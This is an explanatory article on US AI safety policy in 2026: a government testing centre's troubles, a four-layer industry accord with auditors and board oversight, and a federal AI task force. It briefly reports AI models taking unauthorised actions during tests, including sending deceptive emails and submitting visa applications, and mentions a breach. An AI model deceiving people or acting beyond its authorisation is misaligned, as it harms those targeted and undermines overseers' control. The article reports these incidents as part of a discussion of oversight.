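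The centre's own testing has become harder to judge. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the centre's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which appears to summarise the same reporting, adds that the centre had published no regular safety assessments since August and had no permanent director. It puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about 18 times the salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness.

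Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, disclosed in August that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, including sending deceptive emails. Other developers could then check their own models for the same behaviour.

### The four layers of the accord

The White House Accord of September 29 covers more dangers than the June order and does not depend on government testers. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not.

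The table sets out the accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. The dates come from a White House statement after officials met the companies on December 3, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the text leaves open | Milestone |
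|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack into systems | How strict the controls must be | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
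| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who qualifies, what to test and whether to publish the results | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the team and auditor, and ensure the company fixes problems | What to do if the auditor finds a serious danger | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

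The controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The most important addition is the external auditor. The 2023 commitments asked for outside testing of models but not an audit of the company's controls.

A former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies criticised the accord's wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. This criticism is a little harsh, since the text also describes the companies as "committed to doing this". The FTC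 might also treat a company's false claim that it hired an auditor as deceptive, though a promise of "robust" controls is too vague for that.

The accord does not define an independent auditor either. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai warned that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter requirements, but her objection is sound. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships, explain their methods and accept outside checks on their work.

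The scope of an audit matters as much as who carries it out. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's security alert worked but staff let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether the alerts worked might have given the company a good report. A better audit would also have examined what staff did after an alert.

The milestones are in an awkward order because companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. None of the reported dates is for completing an audit. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

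### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

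The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last subject restores some attention to the loss of human control, which Lutnick had left off CAISI's priorities in 2025. If the 120 days run from October 15, they end on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last milestone.

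Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", but that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

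It is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force has no announced power to impose fines. But Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and the administration can withhold contracts, as it did with Anthropic in February.

### A first draft of the law or a reason to wait?

The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." National Law Review considered this the accord's most interesting sentence. Banks and public companies already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. A law that required the same of AI developers might remain useful longer than one that prescribed particular technical safeguards. The FRONTIER Act contains similar ideas.

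Companies also have a practical reason to start audits before the law requires them. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, and the software industry has complained that auditing standards are not ready. If the six companies hire auditors by the end of 2026, the auditors could have a year to learn which tests are useful. Safety frameworks likewise began as company policy and later became state law.

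Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks companies need stronger pressure, and he called for legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord could delay such measures if politicians argue that they should first see whether it works. The signatories might also resist a stricter law once they had paid for audits designed to suit them.

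Clayton compared the task force's approach with finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But the Securities and Exchange Commission also tried voluntary regulation, and its chairman concluded that it did not work. In 2004 the commission began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. It ended the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had failed.

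So far there is little sign that the accord has slowed efforts outside the administration to restrain AI companies. Nine states, including California, sued OpenAI in the seven weeks after the signing, and Trahan proposed stricter federal rules. The argument that the accord could serve as a first draft of a law is also unproven. It depends on auditors finding real problems and legislators learning of them, but the accord does not require a company to show its audit reports to anyone outside the company.
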